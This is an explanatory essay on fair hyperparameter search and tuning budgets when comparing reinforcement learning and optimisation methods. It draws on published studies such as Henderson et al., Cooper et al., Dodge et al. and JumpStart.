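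The same calculation applies to B's best setting, which is a ceiling for about 74% of B's range after ten draws. If ten random settings of A all beat ten random settings of B, the result shows, with about 90% confidence, only that A wins at least 55% of random pairings (0.74 × 0.74). With 59 draws on each side, that share rises to 90%. These calculations assume that the researcher knows each setting's true average, so noise between runs weakens the conclusion further. With a grid, the result covers only the grid's points, and a poor setting could lie between them.

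### Two robots and five networks

Henderson and colleagues published enough data to try the test. They ran TRPO and DDPG with several policy networks and reported the average return of five runs and its standard error, which is the standard deviation divided by the square root of the number of runs. These are the results for the original TRPO code and the version of DDPG in OpenAI's Baselines library:

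| Policy network | TRPO, Hopper | DDPG, Hopper | TRPO, HalfCheetah | DDPG, HalfCheetah |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64, 64 with tanh | 2,674 ± 227 | 1,491 ± 205 | 1,939 ± 140 | 5,325 ± 281 |
| 64, 64 with ReLU | 2,772 ± 211 | 1,632 ± 459 | 3,041 ± 161 | 4,198 ± 606 |
| 64, 64 with leaky ReLU | not reported | 1,384 ± 285 | not reported | 4,094 ± 233 |
| 400, 300 | 2,980 ± 35 | 1,419 ± 313 | 1,791 ± 224 | 5,579 ± 354 |
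| 100, 50, 25 | 3,110 ± 78 | 2,142 ± 436 | 2,151 ± 27 | 5,600 ± 601 |

The numbers in the first column are units per layer. Tanh, ReLU and leaky ReLU are activation functions, which each unit applies to its input. The last two rows use each algorithm's default activation function, which is tanh for TRPO and ReLU for DDPG.

The two methods' average scores do not overlap on either robot, but a different method leads on each. On Hopper, TRPO's lowest average (2,674) is above DDPG's highest (2,142). On HalfCheetah, DDPG's lowest (4,094) is above TRPO's highest (3,041). Choosing a different network from this list could not reverse either ranking.

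On Hopper, the gap between TRPO's worst and DDPG's best is 532. Combining their standard errors gives a standard error for the gap of √(227² + 436²), or about 492. The gap is 1.1 standard errors, below the roughly 1.9 needed to pass Welch's t-test. Of the 20 pairs, 17 pass. The three that fail all involve DDPG's three-layer network, whose score is DDPG's highest and one of its noisiest. If the averages and spreads stayed the same, about 13 runs per setting would be enough for the 532-point gap to pass. But even if they were the true values, a new set of 13 runs would fail about half the time.

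On HalfCheetah, DDPG's worst setting beats TRPO's best by 3.7 standard errors, more than enough to pass the test. The weakest pair involves DDPG with ReLU, which scored 4,198 ± 606, a slightly higher average than DDPG's worst setting but with much more noise. Its lead over TRPO's 3,041 ± 161 is 1.85 standard errors, and the test requires about 2.06. The other 19 pairs pass, so the claim fails because of this one pair.

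On HalfCheetah, DDPG beats ACKTR at the 5% level in all 25 pairings of their five policy networks. ACKTR's scores range from 2,160 to 2,691, and the weakest pair has a gap of 2.1 standard errors, where significance requires 1.9. This comparison was picked from a table that offers several, so the true error rate is above 5%. The result also doesn't hold over a wider set of settings. When Henderson and colleagues varied the network that predicts returns in a second experiment, ACKTR reached 3,362 ± 682 and DDPG fell as low as 3,908 ± 293. DDPG's worst average is still higher than ACKTR's best, but by only 0.7 standard errors.

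### How a test can become too easy

These comparisons use one program for each algorithm, and the separations disappear if other programs count as settings. One of the other two DDPG programs scored as low as 850 on HalfCheetah, below every TRPO score in the table. On Hopper, the TRPO version in the rllab library scored between 1,131 and 1,341, well below DDPG's best. It is reasonable to make a claim about one program, but the claim should name the program rather than the algorithm.

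The choice of program can also make the test too easy. With the Baselines version of TRPO, the highest score on HalfCheetah is 1,045, and DDPG's weakest pair beats it by 5.1 standard errors. But the original TRPO code reached 3,041 on the same robot, so that margin is weaker evidence for DDPG than it looks. The test can mislead whenever B's range misses the region where B works well. Adding more settings doesn't help if they all lie outside that region, which is another reason to check B against its published score.

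A narrow range for A has a similar effect. On Hopper, PPO scored between 2,587 and 2,790 with four of its five policy networks, all above DDPG's best, but it scored 61 with the largest network. A researcher who had left out that network would have found no overlap between the two methods' averages, so one choice about the range can reverse the conclusion.

Dropping failed runs narrows A's range, and this can go unreported. Some training runs *diverge*, meaning the network's values grow out of control and learning breaks down. *Deep Policy Gradient Methods Without Batch Updates, Target Networks, or Replay Buffers* (2024) includes a large random search of 300 settings for each of eight variants of a new algorithm, with ten seeds per setting on each of three robots. The plot shows roughly the top 30 settings for each variant, and only those that never diverged on any seed.

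The researchers wanted to see which additions to the algorithm helped, and the plot suits that purpose. But even its lowest point comes from the top tenth of the settings searched, and readers cannot tell how many settings diverged. For a worst-case claim, the average has to include diverged runs. A simple way to include them is to give each one the score of a random policy in the same environment.

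### Worst-case claims in published work

Bae, Hwang and colleagues (2026) introduced BGP in *Escaping Path Mirages in Offline Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning*. The method learns from a fixed dataset to guide an agent to chosen goals while avoiding unreliable routes. One task uses a four-legged robot in a maze with teleporters that send it to random exits. The researchers conclude that "a single, arbitrarily chosen configuration already outperforms carefully tuned baselines", which sounds like a worst-case win.

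To measure this, they tried 60 settings, trained 16 policies for each, and simulated a user who looks for a good policy by testing them one episode at a time. After only one test episode, the user has in effect picked a policy at random, and would get an average success rate of 65%, compared with 53%, 42% and 39% for the tuned baselines CRL, HIQL and GAS.

The 65% is an average over many random picks, and the 95% interval runs from 12% to 88%. A pick near the bottom of that interval would score below every baseline in the paper, the weakest of which scored 27%. The data are still good evidence that BGP needs little tuning on this task. After 35 test episodes, the interval is 62% to 88%, so nearly every simulated search ends above the best baseline.

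The result also comes from one dataset where BGP has a large lead. On a larger maze without teleporters, BGP's best setting scored 90%, below HIQL's 91% and GAS's 93%. The paper's main comparison uses the best setting found for BGP. For the baselines, it uses official results where they exist, and the researchers reproduced the rest using the tuning procedures in the original papers.

Steckelmacher and colleagues came closer to a worst-case test with BDPI. They drew more than 2,000 random settings for each algorithm and measured the total reward over 800 episodes of Lunar Lander. More than 35% of BDPI's settings beat the best setting of any other algorithm, which was PPO's. BDPI's worst setting also beat most of the other algorithms' settings.

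This claim about a share of settings is useful because a user who tries one random BDPI setting has at least a 35% chance of beating the best PPO setting in the experiment. With seven random settings, the chance that at least one beats it is about 95%.

The search ranges were broad and mostly fair to the competing algorithms. The researchers included the settings known to work well for each algorithm. They also included values that hurt BDPI, such as using only one critic, and stopped below its best number of training passes to limit computation. But they limited the competing algorithms to one copy of the environment at a time, because BDPI can use only one. PPO and ACKTR often train on several copies at once, which the researchers say makes them much more stable, so the limit may have excluded some of the competing algorithms' best settings. The test also covers only one environment.

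Other researchers test only settings close to the one they chose. *Negotiating Team Formation Using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Bachrach, Everett and colleagues, 2020) trained agents to form teams and divide a reward, and compared them with hand-written bots. One bot asked for shares in proportion to each player's resources, and a stronger one used the Shapley value, a measure of bargaining power from game theory. In groups of five learners, an agent earned about 0.203 of the reward on average. A bot that replaced one of the learners earned 0.178 or 0.185, depending on which bot it was. The learners still outperformed the bots, at the same level of statistical significance, when the researchers changed the learning rate, layer sizes, training length and another learning parameter by 25% in either direction.

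A 25% change is small for a learning rate. Changes of up to 25% in either direction span a factor of less than two, while the range that Steckelmacher and colleagues searched spans a factor of 100. The bots also had a hyperparameter, which controls how sharply the chance of accepting an offer rises as the offer improves. Bachrach and colleagues used one value for it and acknowledged that tuning might improve the bots, but they had not optimised their own agents either. The experiment shows that the result does not depend on one lucky choice of settings for the learners. Their conclusion that the agents negotiate at least reasonably well was suitably modest.

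*Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment* (2026) has an even narrower check. Its method adjusts a language model's output using a reward and has two main hyperparameters. The researchers found the best pair of values, then tried two nearby pairs, which scored 1.94 and 2.04 against 1.87 for the best baseline. They describe the method as stable near its best setting, and two points can't support a broader claim than that.

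*Grounding-Aware Judge Reward Reinforcement Learning for Out-of-Domain Face Anti-Spoofing* (2026) compares its method with a baseline, the same kind of model without the reinforcement learning stage. Both models distinguish real faces from fakes, such as photographs held up to a camera. The researchers tried five settings and tested each on two datasets unlike the training data. On one dataset, all five had lower error rates than the baseline, and the worst scored 0.285 against 0.288. On the other, four had lower error rates and the fifth was slightly higher, at 0.432 against 0.431.

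Margins this small could easily be due to chance. The researchers repeated only their best setting with other seeds. All three repeat runs beat the baseline on both datasets, though none matched the best run's 0.409 on the second. This is good evidence that the chosen setting helps, but weaker evidence for their broader conclusion that the gain does not depend on any particular hyperparameter, because they ran each of the other settings only once.

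Wu, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Designing Time Series Experiments in A/B Testing with Transformer Reinforcement Learning*, present a method that decides when a company, such as a ride-hailing platform, should switch between an old policy and a new one to measure the difference as accurately as possible. In a simulated test, the estimate's error was between 0.0027 and 0.0030 under every setting they tried. The best existing design had an error of 0.0036, so even the method's worst setting reduced the error by about 17%.

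However, they changed one hyperparameter at a time and used a single simulated scenario. Two values that are harmless separately could together raise the error above 0.0036, as could a value outside the range they tried.

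## How the choice of search ranges can decide the winner

The best setting reported for a method is only the best of those the researchers tried. Two careful researchers who search different ranges can therefore reach opposite conclusions about the same two methods, and running more seeds will not reveal the problem.

### Same optimisers, different ranges

Cooper, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Hyperparameter Optimization Is Deceiving Us, and How to Stop It*, showed this with image classification. They trained VGG16, a standard image-recognition network, on CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes. They compared optimisers, the rules that use a network's errors to update its weights. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) moves each weight in the direction that reduces the error. Heavy Ball adds momentum from earlier steps to SGD. Adam, which PPO and SAC commonly use, also adapts each weight's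 step to the size of its recent gradients.

The researchers repeated a well-known 2017 experiment by Ashia Wilson and colleagues. When they searched a grid of learning rates and left Adam's other hyperparameters at their defaults, SGD and Heavy Ball classified new images more accurately than Adam. When they also tuned Adam's epsilon hyperparameter, all three optimisers performed about equally well. They ran every setting five times, and the error bars supported both conclusions. A significance test would not have resolved the conflict, because it accounts only for chance differences between runs of the settings that were tested.

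The reason lies in Adam's update rule. For each weight, Adam takes a step of

α · m / (√v + ε),

where α is the learning rate, m is a running average of recent gradients, v is a running average of their squares and ε is epsilon. The default epsilon is 10⁻⁸, which mainly prevents division by zero. If epsilon is enormous, √v hardly matters and the step becomes (α/ε) · m, which is gradient descent with momentum. In one recorded trial, the learning rate was 6.5 × 10¹⁰ and epsilon was 1.1 × 10¹¹. Those numbers look absurd, but their ratio is an ordinary learning rate of about 0.6.

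Cooper and colleagues were therefore confident of the tie before they ran any experiments. Adam caught up by ceasing to be adaptive, so the second experiment is poor evidence that adaptive step sizes are as good as fixed ones. But it does refute the broad claim that Adam does worse however anyone tunes it. The researchers suggest that a narrower claim, about Adam with a small epsilon, might have survived.

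In their second example, they trained a language model with Heavy Ball and with Nesterov, another form of momentum, and tuned only the learning rate. Nesterov won when the grid was 1, 5, 10, 15 and so on up to 40, but Heavy Ball won when some of those values were removed, leaving 10, 20, 30 and 40.

### The demon

Cooper and colleagues start with the *log* to decide when a reader can trust the outcome of a search. The log records the code, the seeds, the ranges, every score and the time taken, so that the search can be repeated. A comparison then consists of the searches that produce the logs and the rule for drawing a conclusion from them. The usual rule is to choose the algorithm whose log contains the highest score.

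They then imagine a demon who wants to mislead the reader. The demon may choose the search ranges and seeds, run many searches and erase any log it dislikes, but it cannot control the random number generator, so it cannot know in advance which seed will be lucky. A comparison is deceptive if the demon has one strategy that is certain to produce the conclusion "A is better" and another that is certain to produce "A is not better", each taking no longer than a time limit *t* on average.

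The time limit is essential because a demon with unlimited time could rerun a random search until it got the result it wanted. If 5% of searches gave a misleading result, the demon would need 20 searches on average. The demon stands for the worst combination of choices that even a well-meaning researcher might make by habit or accident. The framework uses logic rather than probability because researchers do not draw their ranges at random, so there is no obvious distribution to use in a statistical test.

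A skeptical reader should therefore accept "A is better" only if the logs support it and the demon could not have produced logs supporting the opposite within the time limit. Under this rule, the demon cannot lead the reader to both conclusions. The reader accepts "A is not better" only when the demon has produced logs supporting it, and those logs rule out accepting "A is better". The rule is hard to apply in practice because checking every strategy open to the demon is usually impossible.

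### A defended random search

Cooper and colleagues therefore propose a version of random search that a researcher can run in practice. The researcher makes one search of *K* × *R* trials, splits it into *R* groups of *K*, and applies the usual rule to each group. The researcher accepts a conclusion only if all *R* groups support it, and otherwise concludes nothing. The log must come from a single search of exactly *K* × *R* trials, so the demon gains nothing by combining the good parts of several searches.

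The defence works if

*R* ≥ √(*t* · e^(γ*K*) / *K*).

Here *t* is the maximum number of trials the demon can run, and γ limits how much the permitted search distributions can differ. No region of settings may be more than e^γ times as likely under one distribution as under another. For example, with groups of ten trials and a limit of 10,000 trials, the formula requires 53 groups, or 530 trials, if the distributions can differ by about 10% (γ = 0.1). If a region can be twice as likely under one distribution as under another, the formula requires 1,012 groups, or 10,120 trials, which exceeds the demon's limit.

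No finite γ can relate a search range that excludes some values to one that includes them, because the excluded values have a probability of zero. The theorem therefore protects only against different weightings of a range that everybody already accepts. It does not cover the change that reversed the result for Adam, because fixing epsilon at 10⁻⁸ and searching it between 10¹⁰ and 10¹² exclude each other's values.

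Unanimity is also a strict requirement. If each group had a 90% chance of reaching the right verdict, all 53 groups would reach it only about 0.4% of the time. The researchers relaxed the rule. They went back to VGG16 and ran 200 random trials of each optimiser, then drew 11 logs at random and took the majority verdict. They repeated the draw and the vote 10,000 times and accepted a conclusion if a large enough share of the majorities agreed.

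| Comparison | Majorities finding Adam no worse | Conclusion at a 75% threshold | At 80% | At 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SGD and Adam | 78.8% | Adam no worse | None | None |
| Heavy Ball and Adam | 83.2% | Adam no worse | Adam no worse | None |

This result is more cautious than those of the grid searches, which is reasonable given that the best trials of all three optimisers were between 92.1% and 92.5% accurate. But majority votes exaggerate small leads. If Adam matched or beat SGD in only about 62% of single comparisons, we would expect its share among votes of 11 to be 78.8%. With votes of 101, the same 62% would give a share of about 99%, and the verdict at the 90% threshold would change from "none" to "Adam no worse". The number of logs per vote can therefore also decide the outcome.

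The ranges in this experiment were not even-handed either. Before the main search, the researchers ran a coarse search over Adam's epsilon from 10⁻¹² to 10¹², with one run at each power of ten. They narrowed the range towards the best scores until it ran from 10¹⁰ to 10¹², and kept the ratio of learning rate to epsilon between 0.5 and 0.7. Nearly every Adam trial then scored above 91%. Heavy Ball's trials covered learning rates from almost 0 to almost 1, and dozens of them ended at 10%, the accuracy of guessing among ten classes. Yet Heavy Ball also had the best single trial (92.44%, against 92.14% for Adam). Its poor result in the votes is probably due more to the width of its range than to the optimiser.

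Cooper and colleagues' defence prevents the procedure from supporting opposite conclusions within the time limit, but they state that it does not guarantee that the search identifies the better algorithm. If every permitted range misses the region where one method works well, the defended search can be consistently wrong.

### When one method contains another

Readers can sometimes tell from the algorithms themselves that a search has gone wrong. Dami Choi and colleagues, who proposed tuning epsilon, pointed out in 2019 that some optimisers are special cases of others. Suppose every setting of method B has a setting of method A that trains in exactly the same way. The best setting of A is then at least as good as the best setting of B. If A loses, either the search missed the settings that match B's or the scores were too noisy to show the tie.

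Reinforcement learning has such pairs too. PPO with an entropy bonus contains PPO without one, because the coefficient can be zero. TD(λ), a family of methods for predicting returns, contains the older method TD as the case λ = 0. If a tuned TD(λ) clearly loses to TD, the search has failed. This also gives a quick way to test a search range. If the range includes the values that reduce the general method to the simple one, the general method's best score should be at least as high as the simple method's.

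However, good settings may exist and still be hard to find. Teja S, Mai and colleagues (2019) argue in *Optimizer Benchmarking Needs to Account for Hyperparameter Tuning* that comparing the best attainable scores assumes an infinite tuning budget. On their nine tasks, tuning only Adam's learning rate was the most reliable choice even with large budgets, although tuning all of Adam's hyperparameters could in principle never do worse. A user with 20 trials may reasonably prefer to tune only the learning rate. When a general method loses to its own special case, the search has missed settings that would at least match it, but users may miss them too.

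Teja S and colleagues also criticise Choi and colleagues for choosing ranges by hand for each dataset, which reintroduces the experimenter's judgement. They propose defining a method as an update rule together with a probability distribution over its hyperparameters. A method's designers should publish both, and the distribution should be the same for every task. Adam's designers, for example, say only that two of its hyperparameters should be close to 1. A distribution for these could draw the distance from 1 evenly on a logarithmic scale between 10⁻¹⁰ and 10⁻¹. Nobody running a comparison could then handicap a baseline by choosing a bad range for it.

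This seems like a good convention for new methods, but it moves the judgement to the designers, who may have chosen their distribution by tuning on the same benchmarks. Most reinforcement learning baselines also come with default values and no distribution, so for now whoever runs the comparison still has to choose one.

### How to set the ranges

The first step is to collect the values published as good for each method and make sure the search ranges include them, which matters most for the baselines. A baseline's designers had a strong incentive to tune it well, so Patterson and colleagues recommend testing it in environments where earlier work found that it does well. Published values are only a starting point, since a SAC setting tuned for HalfCheetah probably won't suit a very different task.

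Where no paper gives guidance, one option is to use the same range for similar hyperparameters in every method. *Descending through a Crowded Valley* (2020), a large benchmark of optimisers, does roughly this, but acknowledges that the right range can differ between optimisers and that a bad search distribution ruins performance. In an extreme case, a learning-rate range that suits SGD would contain no good settings for Adam with a huge epsilon.

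The next step is a coarse pilot search over wide ranges, usually in powers of two or ten. Patterson and colleagues suggest plotting score against each hyperparameter. If the curve rises and falls smoothly, the range is probably adequate. A sharp spike calls for more values around it, because the true peak may lie between two grid points. If the best value is at the end of the range, the researcher should extend the range and search again. For example, if a pilot for PPO tries learning rates from 0.00003 to 0.003 and 0.003 scores best, the researcher should add 0.01 and perhaps 0.03, and stop only when the score drops. Cooper and colleagues likewise advise extending a range until performance starts to degrade. Some edges are natural limits, such as an entropy coefficient of zero, and need no extension. In a worst-versus-best comparison, this advice applies to the baseline's range, since deliberately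 adding bad values for the new method would make it fail automatically.

Using pilot runs to narrow a search range is risky because one lucky run can lead a researcher to the wrong region. *Descending through a Crowded Valley* uses a safer rule for its largest searches, keeping the range wide enough to contain all of the top 20% of earlier trials. The same rule should apply to every method, because a researcher who extends the range only when their own method's best value is on the edge gives that method extra chances.

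After the pilot, the researcher fixes the ranges and runs the comparison. A range extended during the pilot still counts as fixed in advance, provided that the researcher set the rule for extending it beforehand and changes nothing after seeing which method won. The paper should report the ranges, the scale on which the search sampled them, and any extensions.

### Checking the edges

*JumpStart Your Policy Learning with Lessons from 160,000 Training Runs*, a 2026 study of learning from fixed datasets, includes a check that any large search can copy. The researchers counted how many trials had at least one hyperparameter within 5% of either end of its range, and compared the share among the best 10% of trials with the share among all trials. A higher share among the best trials would suggest that even better settings lie outside the ranges.

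The median difference across nine algorithms was 0.1 percentage points, and the researchers concluded that their ranges were wide enough. The comparison with all trials is necessary because trials often have a hyperparameter near an edge. If four hyperparameters are drawn evenly and independently, about 34% of trials have at least one near an edge (1 − 0.9⁴), and with 15 the figure is 79%. In the study, 34% to 85% of all trials did, depending on the algorithm.

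But two methods had differences larger than the median: 4.8 points for CQL, which makes cautious predictions about actions missing from the data, and 3.1 points for ReBRAC, another method for fixed datasets. These differences may matter more than they appear to. If a method had 15 hyperparameters, 14 of them with good ranges, and the last range were so narrow that 30% of the best trials fell near its edges instead of the usual 10%, the overall difference would still be only about 4.6 points. CQL's 4.8 is therefore compatible with one badly chosen range, though it could also be due to chance or several mild effects.

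CQL was also among the weakest algorithms on the study's continuous-control tasks, so a problem with its search ranges could have affected its rank. However, the researchers got similar scores when they ran the original CQL code with published settings, which makes a large effect less likely. They give no edge counts for Diffusion Policy, the other weak performer.

The study's use of model-based search alongside random search also weakens the check, because model-based search favours promising regions. If those regions are at an edge, the other trials will gather there along with the best ones, and the difference between the two groups will shrink. Counting each hyperparameter separately and comparing the best trials with evenly spread draws would largely fix both problems without extra training.

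### Is any range neutral?

A critic could object that choosing search ranges carefully only hides an arbitrary choice, because every finite range favours some methods. The sampling scale does too. Suppose a random search draws learning rates between 0.0001 and 0.01. If it draws them evenly, about 91% will be above 0.001. If it draws them evenly on a logarithmic scale, about half will be. The range is the same in both searches, but a method that needs small learning rates will probably do better in the second.

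Patterson and colleagues accept that no precise procedure gives a perfectly fair experiment, and write that the best a researcher can do is try to be fair and make justifiable choices. Cooper and colleagues largely agree, adding that what counts as reasonable depends on what the research community accepts.

No search range is neutral, but some are clearly worse than others. A range is flawed if it omits a baseline's published best setting, or if its best value lies on an edge that the researcher could have extended. Readers can check for both flaws if the paper publishes its ranges and scores. Because they can't check whether the researcher was sincere, a justification written before the results is more credible than one written afterwards.

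When two ranges are equally defensible, the researcher can search both. If the same method wins in both, the winner doesn't depend on which range is used. If the winner changes, as it did with the two learning-rate grids for Nesterov and Heavy Ball, the paper should report both results and leave the ranking open.

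## Giving both sides a comparable tuning budget

A researcher who has fixed the search ranges still has to decide how thoroughly to search them. Eimer, Lindauer and Raileanu (2023), in *Hyperparameters in Reinforcement Learning and How To Tune Them*, recommend giving a new method and its baselines the same tuning budget. That is good advice, but researchers count budgets in different units, and the choice of unit can favour one method.

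### What "equal" can mean

Suppose method A has two hyperparameters and method B has four, and a researcher tries three values of each. A then has 9 possible settings and B has 81.

When two methods get the same small number of trials, the one with fewer hyperparameters has the advantage. Suppose method A has two hyperparameters, method B has four, and a setting works well only when every hyperparameter falls in the best third of its range. A random draw then works well one time in 9 for A and one time in 81 for B. After 20 trials, the chance of having found a good setting is 91% for A and 22% for B, and B needs about 190 trials to reach 91%. The gap is smaller if only one or two of B's hyperparameters matter.

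Many researchers instead try the same number of values per hyperparameter, which gives B 81 trials and A only 9. The additional trials help B even if its extra hyperparameters do nothing. If all settings of both methods were equally good and their scores differed only by chance, B's best score would average about 2.4 standard deviations above the true mean, and A's only about 1.5.

If both methods get the same total number of environment steps, testing more settings means shorter runs. With 90 million steps each, A could train each of its 9 settings for 10 million steps, while B could train each of its 81 for only about 1.1 million. This favours A unless B learns quickly.

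Equal computation favours methods whose updates need little compute, and also methods with fast code. Jackson, Berdica and colleagues (2025), in *A Clean Slate for Offline RL*, timed several offline methods over a million updates on one graphics processor. With their code, an hour is enough for about 35 runs of behavioural cloning, which imitates the actions in the dataset, but only 6 runs of CQL. In an older library, a single CQL run takes 3.4 hours. Eimer and colleagues advise using comparable hardware when the budget is running time, and these timings suggest that the code should be comparable too. A method with more hyperparameters needs more runs to tune, so it is at a disadvantage if each run takes as much computation as the other method's.

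Using the same search tool for both methods doesn't determine how long to search, and the tool may work better for one method than the other. Eimer and colleagues tuned PPO on Acrobot, a task in which a two-link arm swings itself up, with a budget of 10 full runs per search. They used PB2, which changes the settings of a group of agents during training, and DEHB, which tries many settings in short runs and continues only the best. As the number of tuned hyperparameters rose from 1 to 3 to 11, PB2's result worsened from 94 to 193 to 305 (lower is better), while DEHB's stayed at 71 or 72. When they tuned SAC on a pendulum task, PB2's results improved with more hyperparameters and DEHB's got worse. These scores come from the seeds used for tuning, so they are optimistic, but they show that the same tool can favour either method.

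For most comparisons in simulation, the same number of random trials per method is the easiest budget to defend, if each trial trains until its learning curve levels off. An equal number of trials can handicap the method with more hyperparameters, but a user who runs that many trials would face the same handicap. If the user will train on a real robot, the researcher should instead give each method the same number of environment steps.

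### How the best score grows with the budget

Researchers don't have to choose a single number of trials, because one large random search also shows what smaller searches would have found. Dodge, Gururangan and colleagues (2019), in *Show Your Work*, proposed plotting the expected best score after *n* trials:

expected best of *n* = Σ *v* · [P(V ≤ *v*)ⁿ − P(V < *v*)ⁿ]

The sum runs over the scores *v* that the search found, and P(V ≤ *v*) is the share of trials that scored *v* or less. The expression in brackets is the probability that the best of *n* random trials equals *v*, which happens when all of them score at most *v* but not all score below it. For example, if three settings scored 1,000, 2,000 and 3,000, the expected best is 2,000 after one trial, 2,444 after two and 2,667 after three.

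The curve starts at the average score of all settings, which is what a user can expect from one random try, and rises towards the best score in the search. It therefore lets readers compare both typical and best settings without extra training.

Dodge and colleagues ran 50 random trials each of logistic regression and a small neural network on classifying the sentiment of sentences. Logistic regression had higher expected accuracy with fewer than 10 trials, and the neural network had higher expected accuracy with more. They also plotted expected accuracy against training time for three ways of representing words. The simplest was best for budgets under two hours, an intermediate one for budgets between about six hours and a day, and the most computationally expensive one for budgets such as ten days.

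Readers can also use the curve to estimate a tuning budget that a paper left out. Dodge and colleagues used it to work out how much search it would take to match published scores, and estimated that one paper had used about 18 days of GPU time without reporting it. In another paper, the baselines seemed to have had too small a budget.

The formula assumes random search, so it does not apply to model-based search or hand tuning, where earlier scores influence later trials. It also can't predict results for more trials than the researcher ran.

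Kurenkov and Kolesnikov (2021), in *Showing Your Offline Reinforcement Learning Work*, applied the idea to offline reinforcement learning. Their budget is the number of trained policies that a user can afford to try in the real environment. They took another group's published results for the one-legged hopper and calculated the expected best return for each budget:

| Method | 1 policy | 2 | 3 | 4 | 8 | 15 | 30 | Settings tried |
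|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BC | 1,794 | 2,057 | 2,179 | – | – | – | – | 3 |
| CQL | 1,773 | 1,954 | 2,072 | 2,161 | 2,391 | 2,603 | 2,832 | 30 |
| PLAS | 1,475 | 1,833 | 1,996 | 2,096 | 2,316 | 2,507 | – | 15 |
| CRR | 1,013 | 1,339 | 1,477 | 1,545 | 1,636 | – | – | 12 |
| BREMEN | 883 | 1,148 | 1,318 | 1,439 | 1,691 | – | – | 12 |

CQL's best score is well above BC's, 2,832 to 2,179, but CQL had ten times as many hyperparameter settings. BC leads when only one to three policies can be tested. CRR and BREMEN, two other offline methods, also swap order between budgets of 4 and 8 policies.

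However, BC's lead at three policies depends on how the figures are calculated. The numbers in the table are consistent with sampling settings without repeats, whereas Dodge and colleagues' formula allows repeats and so gives lower values. *Showing Your Work Doesn't Always Work* (2020) criticises the formula for this bias. With repeats allowed, BC's figure at a budget of three drops to about 2,055 and CQL's to about 2,060, so BC no longer leads. Kurenkov and Kolesnikov cite a later study that found the original formula more accurate overall, but neither version is reliable when a method has only three settings.

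They therefore ran their own comparison, with the same number of hyperparameter settings for each of BC, CQL and TD3+BC (a version of TD3 that stays close to the actions in the dataset). The tasks came from energy management, finance and industrial control. BC was still competitive when the budget was small.

### Counting test episodes

Kurenkov and Kolesnikov assume that a user who tries a policy learns how good it is. In practice, one episode gives only a noisy estimate. Jackson and colleagues included this noise in a test that measures the budget in episodes.

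Like Teja S and colleagues, the researchers treat the hyperparameter sampling ranges as part of a method and use the same ones on every dataset. They draw 20 random settings, train one policy with each, and measure every policy's true average return over many episodes. They then simulate a user who picks 8 of the policies at random and tests them one episode at a time. A standard rule chooses which policy to test next, favouring those that have scored well or have rarely been tested. After each episode, the researchers record the true average return of the policy that currently looks best. They repeat the simulation 500 times and plot the average against the number of episodes.

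Jackson and colleagues compared ten existing algorithms on nine datasets. None did well on all of them. ReBRAC was best at one or more tuning budgets on five datasets, and IQL, which learns the value of actions without considering any that are missing from the data, did so on four. Three methods that learn a model of the environment ranked sixth or lower at every budget on all the datasets that did not involve walking or running. Their designers had originally tested them only on simulated robots that walk or run.

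Sometimes the score fell as the user tested more. On one hopper dataset, some of ReBRAC's policies were worse on average than others but had occasional excellent episodes. Jackson and colleagues call these *distractor policies*. Suppose four policies always return 2,000, and four others return 3,000 a third of the time and 500 otherwise, for an average of 1,333. A user who picks at random gets 1,667 on average. A user who tests each policy once and keeps the highest scorer picks a distractor 80% of the time and gets about 1,465 on average.

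The researchers also used the test on a new algorithm, TD3-AWR, which combines parts of ReBRAC and IQL. Its curve stayed above ReBRAC's on six of nine datasets and below it on one. On some datasets, it led after a few test episodes despite having more hyperparameters to search, so a larger search space does not always handicap a method at a small budget.

This protocol ignores the resources used for training. That suits a company with plenty of computers and one expensive robot, but not a researcher who spends most of their resources on training.

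### JumpStart: 200 trials for each method

*JumpStart Your Policy Learning with Lessons from 160,000 Training Runs* (September 2026) reports on 162,864 policies trained with ten algorithms on 114 fixed datasets, half from simulated robots and mazes and half from Atari games, using nearly a million GPU hours. Five algorithms ran on both halves and five only on the robots and mazes. Most algorithms got 200 trials per dataset, but some got fewer (VQ-BeT averaged 155). Trial length differed between algorithms because the researchers set it to the shortest at which rewards levelled off in pilot runs.

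They first checked how much the search improved on published baselines. They ran the original code for five algorithms, using the designers' tuning advice or the hyperparameters published for the most similar dataset, and compared the results with their own tuned versions on 49 datasets. Tuning raised the scores substantially and put IQL ahead of BCQ, which restricts the agent to actions similar to those in the data. This held for both the interquartile mean (the average of the middle half of the normalised scores) and the optimality gap (the average shortfall from the policy that generated the data).

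The tuned versions had a large search on every dataset and the published settings had little or none, so the gain partly measures the value of per-environment tuning and doesn't necessarily mean that earlier researchers were careless. But a new method could beat the published BCQ or IQL without being better than either, as with TRPO's published score on HalfCheetah.

Simple baselines also benefited from tuning. BC often ranks near the bottom in published comparisons, but after tuning it ranked in the middle on robot and maze tasks. On Atari, a version of BC that copies only the higher-scoring episodes came first and ordinary BC came second.

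The researchers then checked how many of the 200 trials were necessary. On the robot and maze tasks, most of the improvement came in the first 25 to 50 trials, but the ranking of algorithms took longer to approach the final one. A search can therefore find good settings for every method before it reliably shows which method is better. On Atari, the ranking mostly settled after 10 to 25 trials, while the best scores kept rising. One reason may be that BCQ did so badly there that it was easy to rank below the other four algorithms.

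The study's recommendation of 25 to 50 trials as a practical compromise seems reasonable for finding a good setting, but a close comparison may need more. The results also can't show that 200 trials are enough, because they measure agreement with the study's own 200-trial ranking.

JumpStart also compares trying more settings with running more seeds on a limited budget. For 731 combinations of algorithm and dataset, the researchers compared the spread of scores across settings with the spread across five seeds of one good setting. The spread across settings was larger in 92% of cases, or 83% after they removed outlying settings. Among the best quarter of settings, the two spreads were similar.

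Each setting had only one run in the search, so the spread across settings includes chance differences between runs. Even if settings made no difference, their spread would exceed that of five seeds about 60% of the time, assuming scores follow a bell curve. The researchers also measured seed variation at a strong setting, which may understate it, because Eimer and colleagues found that mediocre settings tend to vary more from seed to seed. Still, the observed 83% to 92% is well above 60%. Early in a search, another setting is usually more useful than another seed, but once the search has narrowed to a few good settings, extra seeds matter as much.

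Some users can't run any search, so the researchers looked for better defaults. For each hyperparameter, they took the median value among the top 10% of trials in other environments. On 25 held-out environments, these defaults reached an interquartile mean of 0.70, compared with 0.47 for a popular library's defaults and 0.93 for full tuning. A baseline with no tuning budget can therefore get about half the benefit of tuning if someone else has published a large search.

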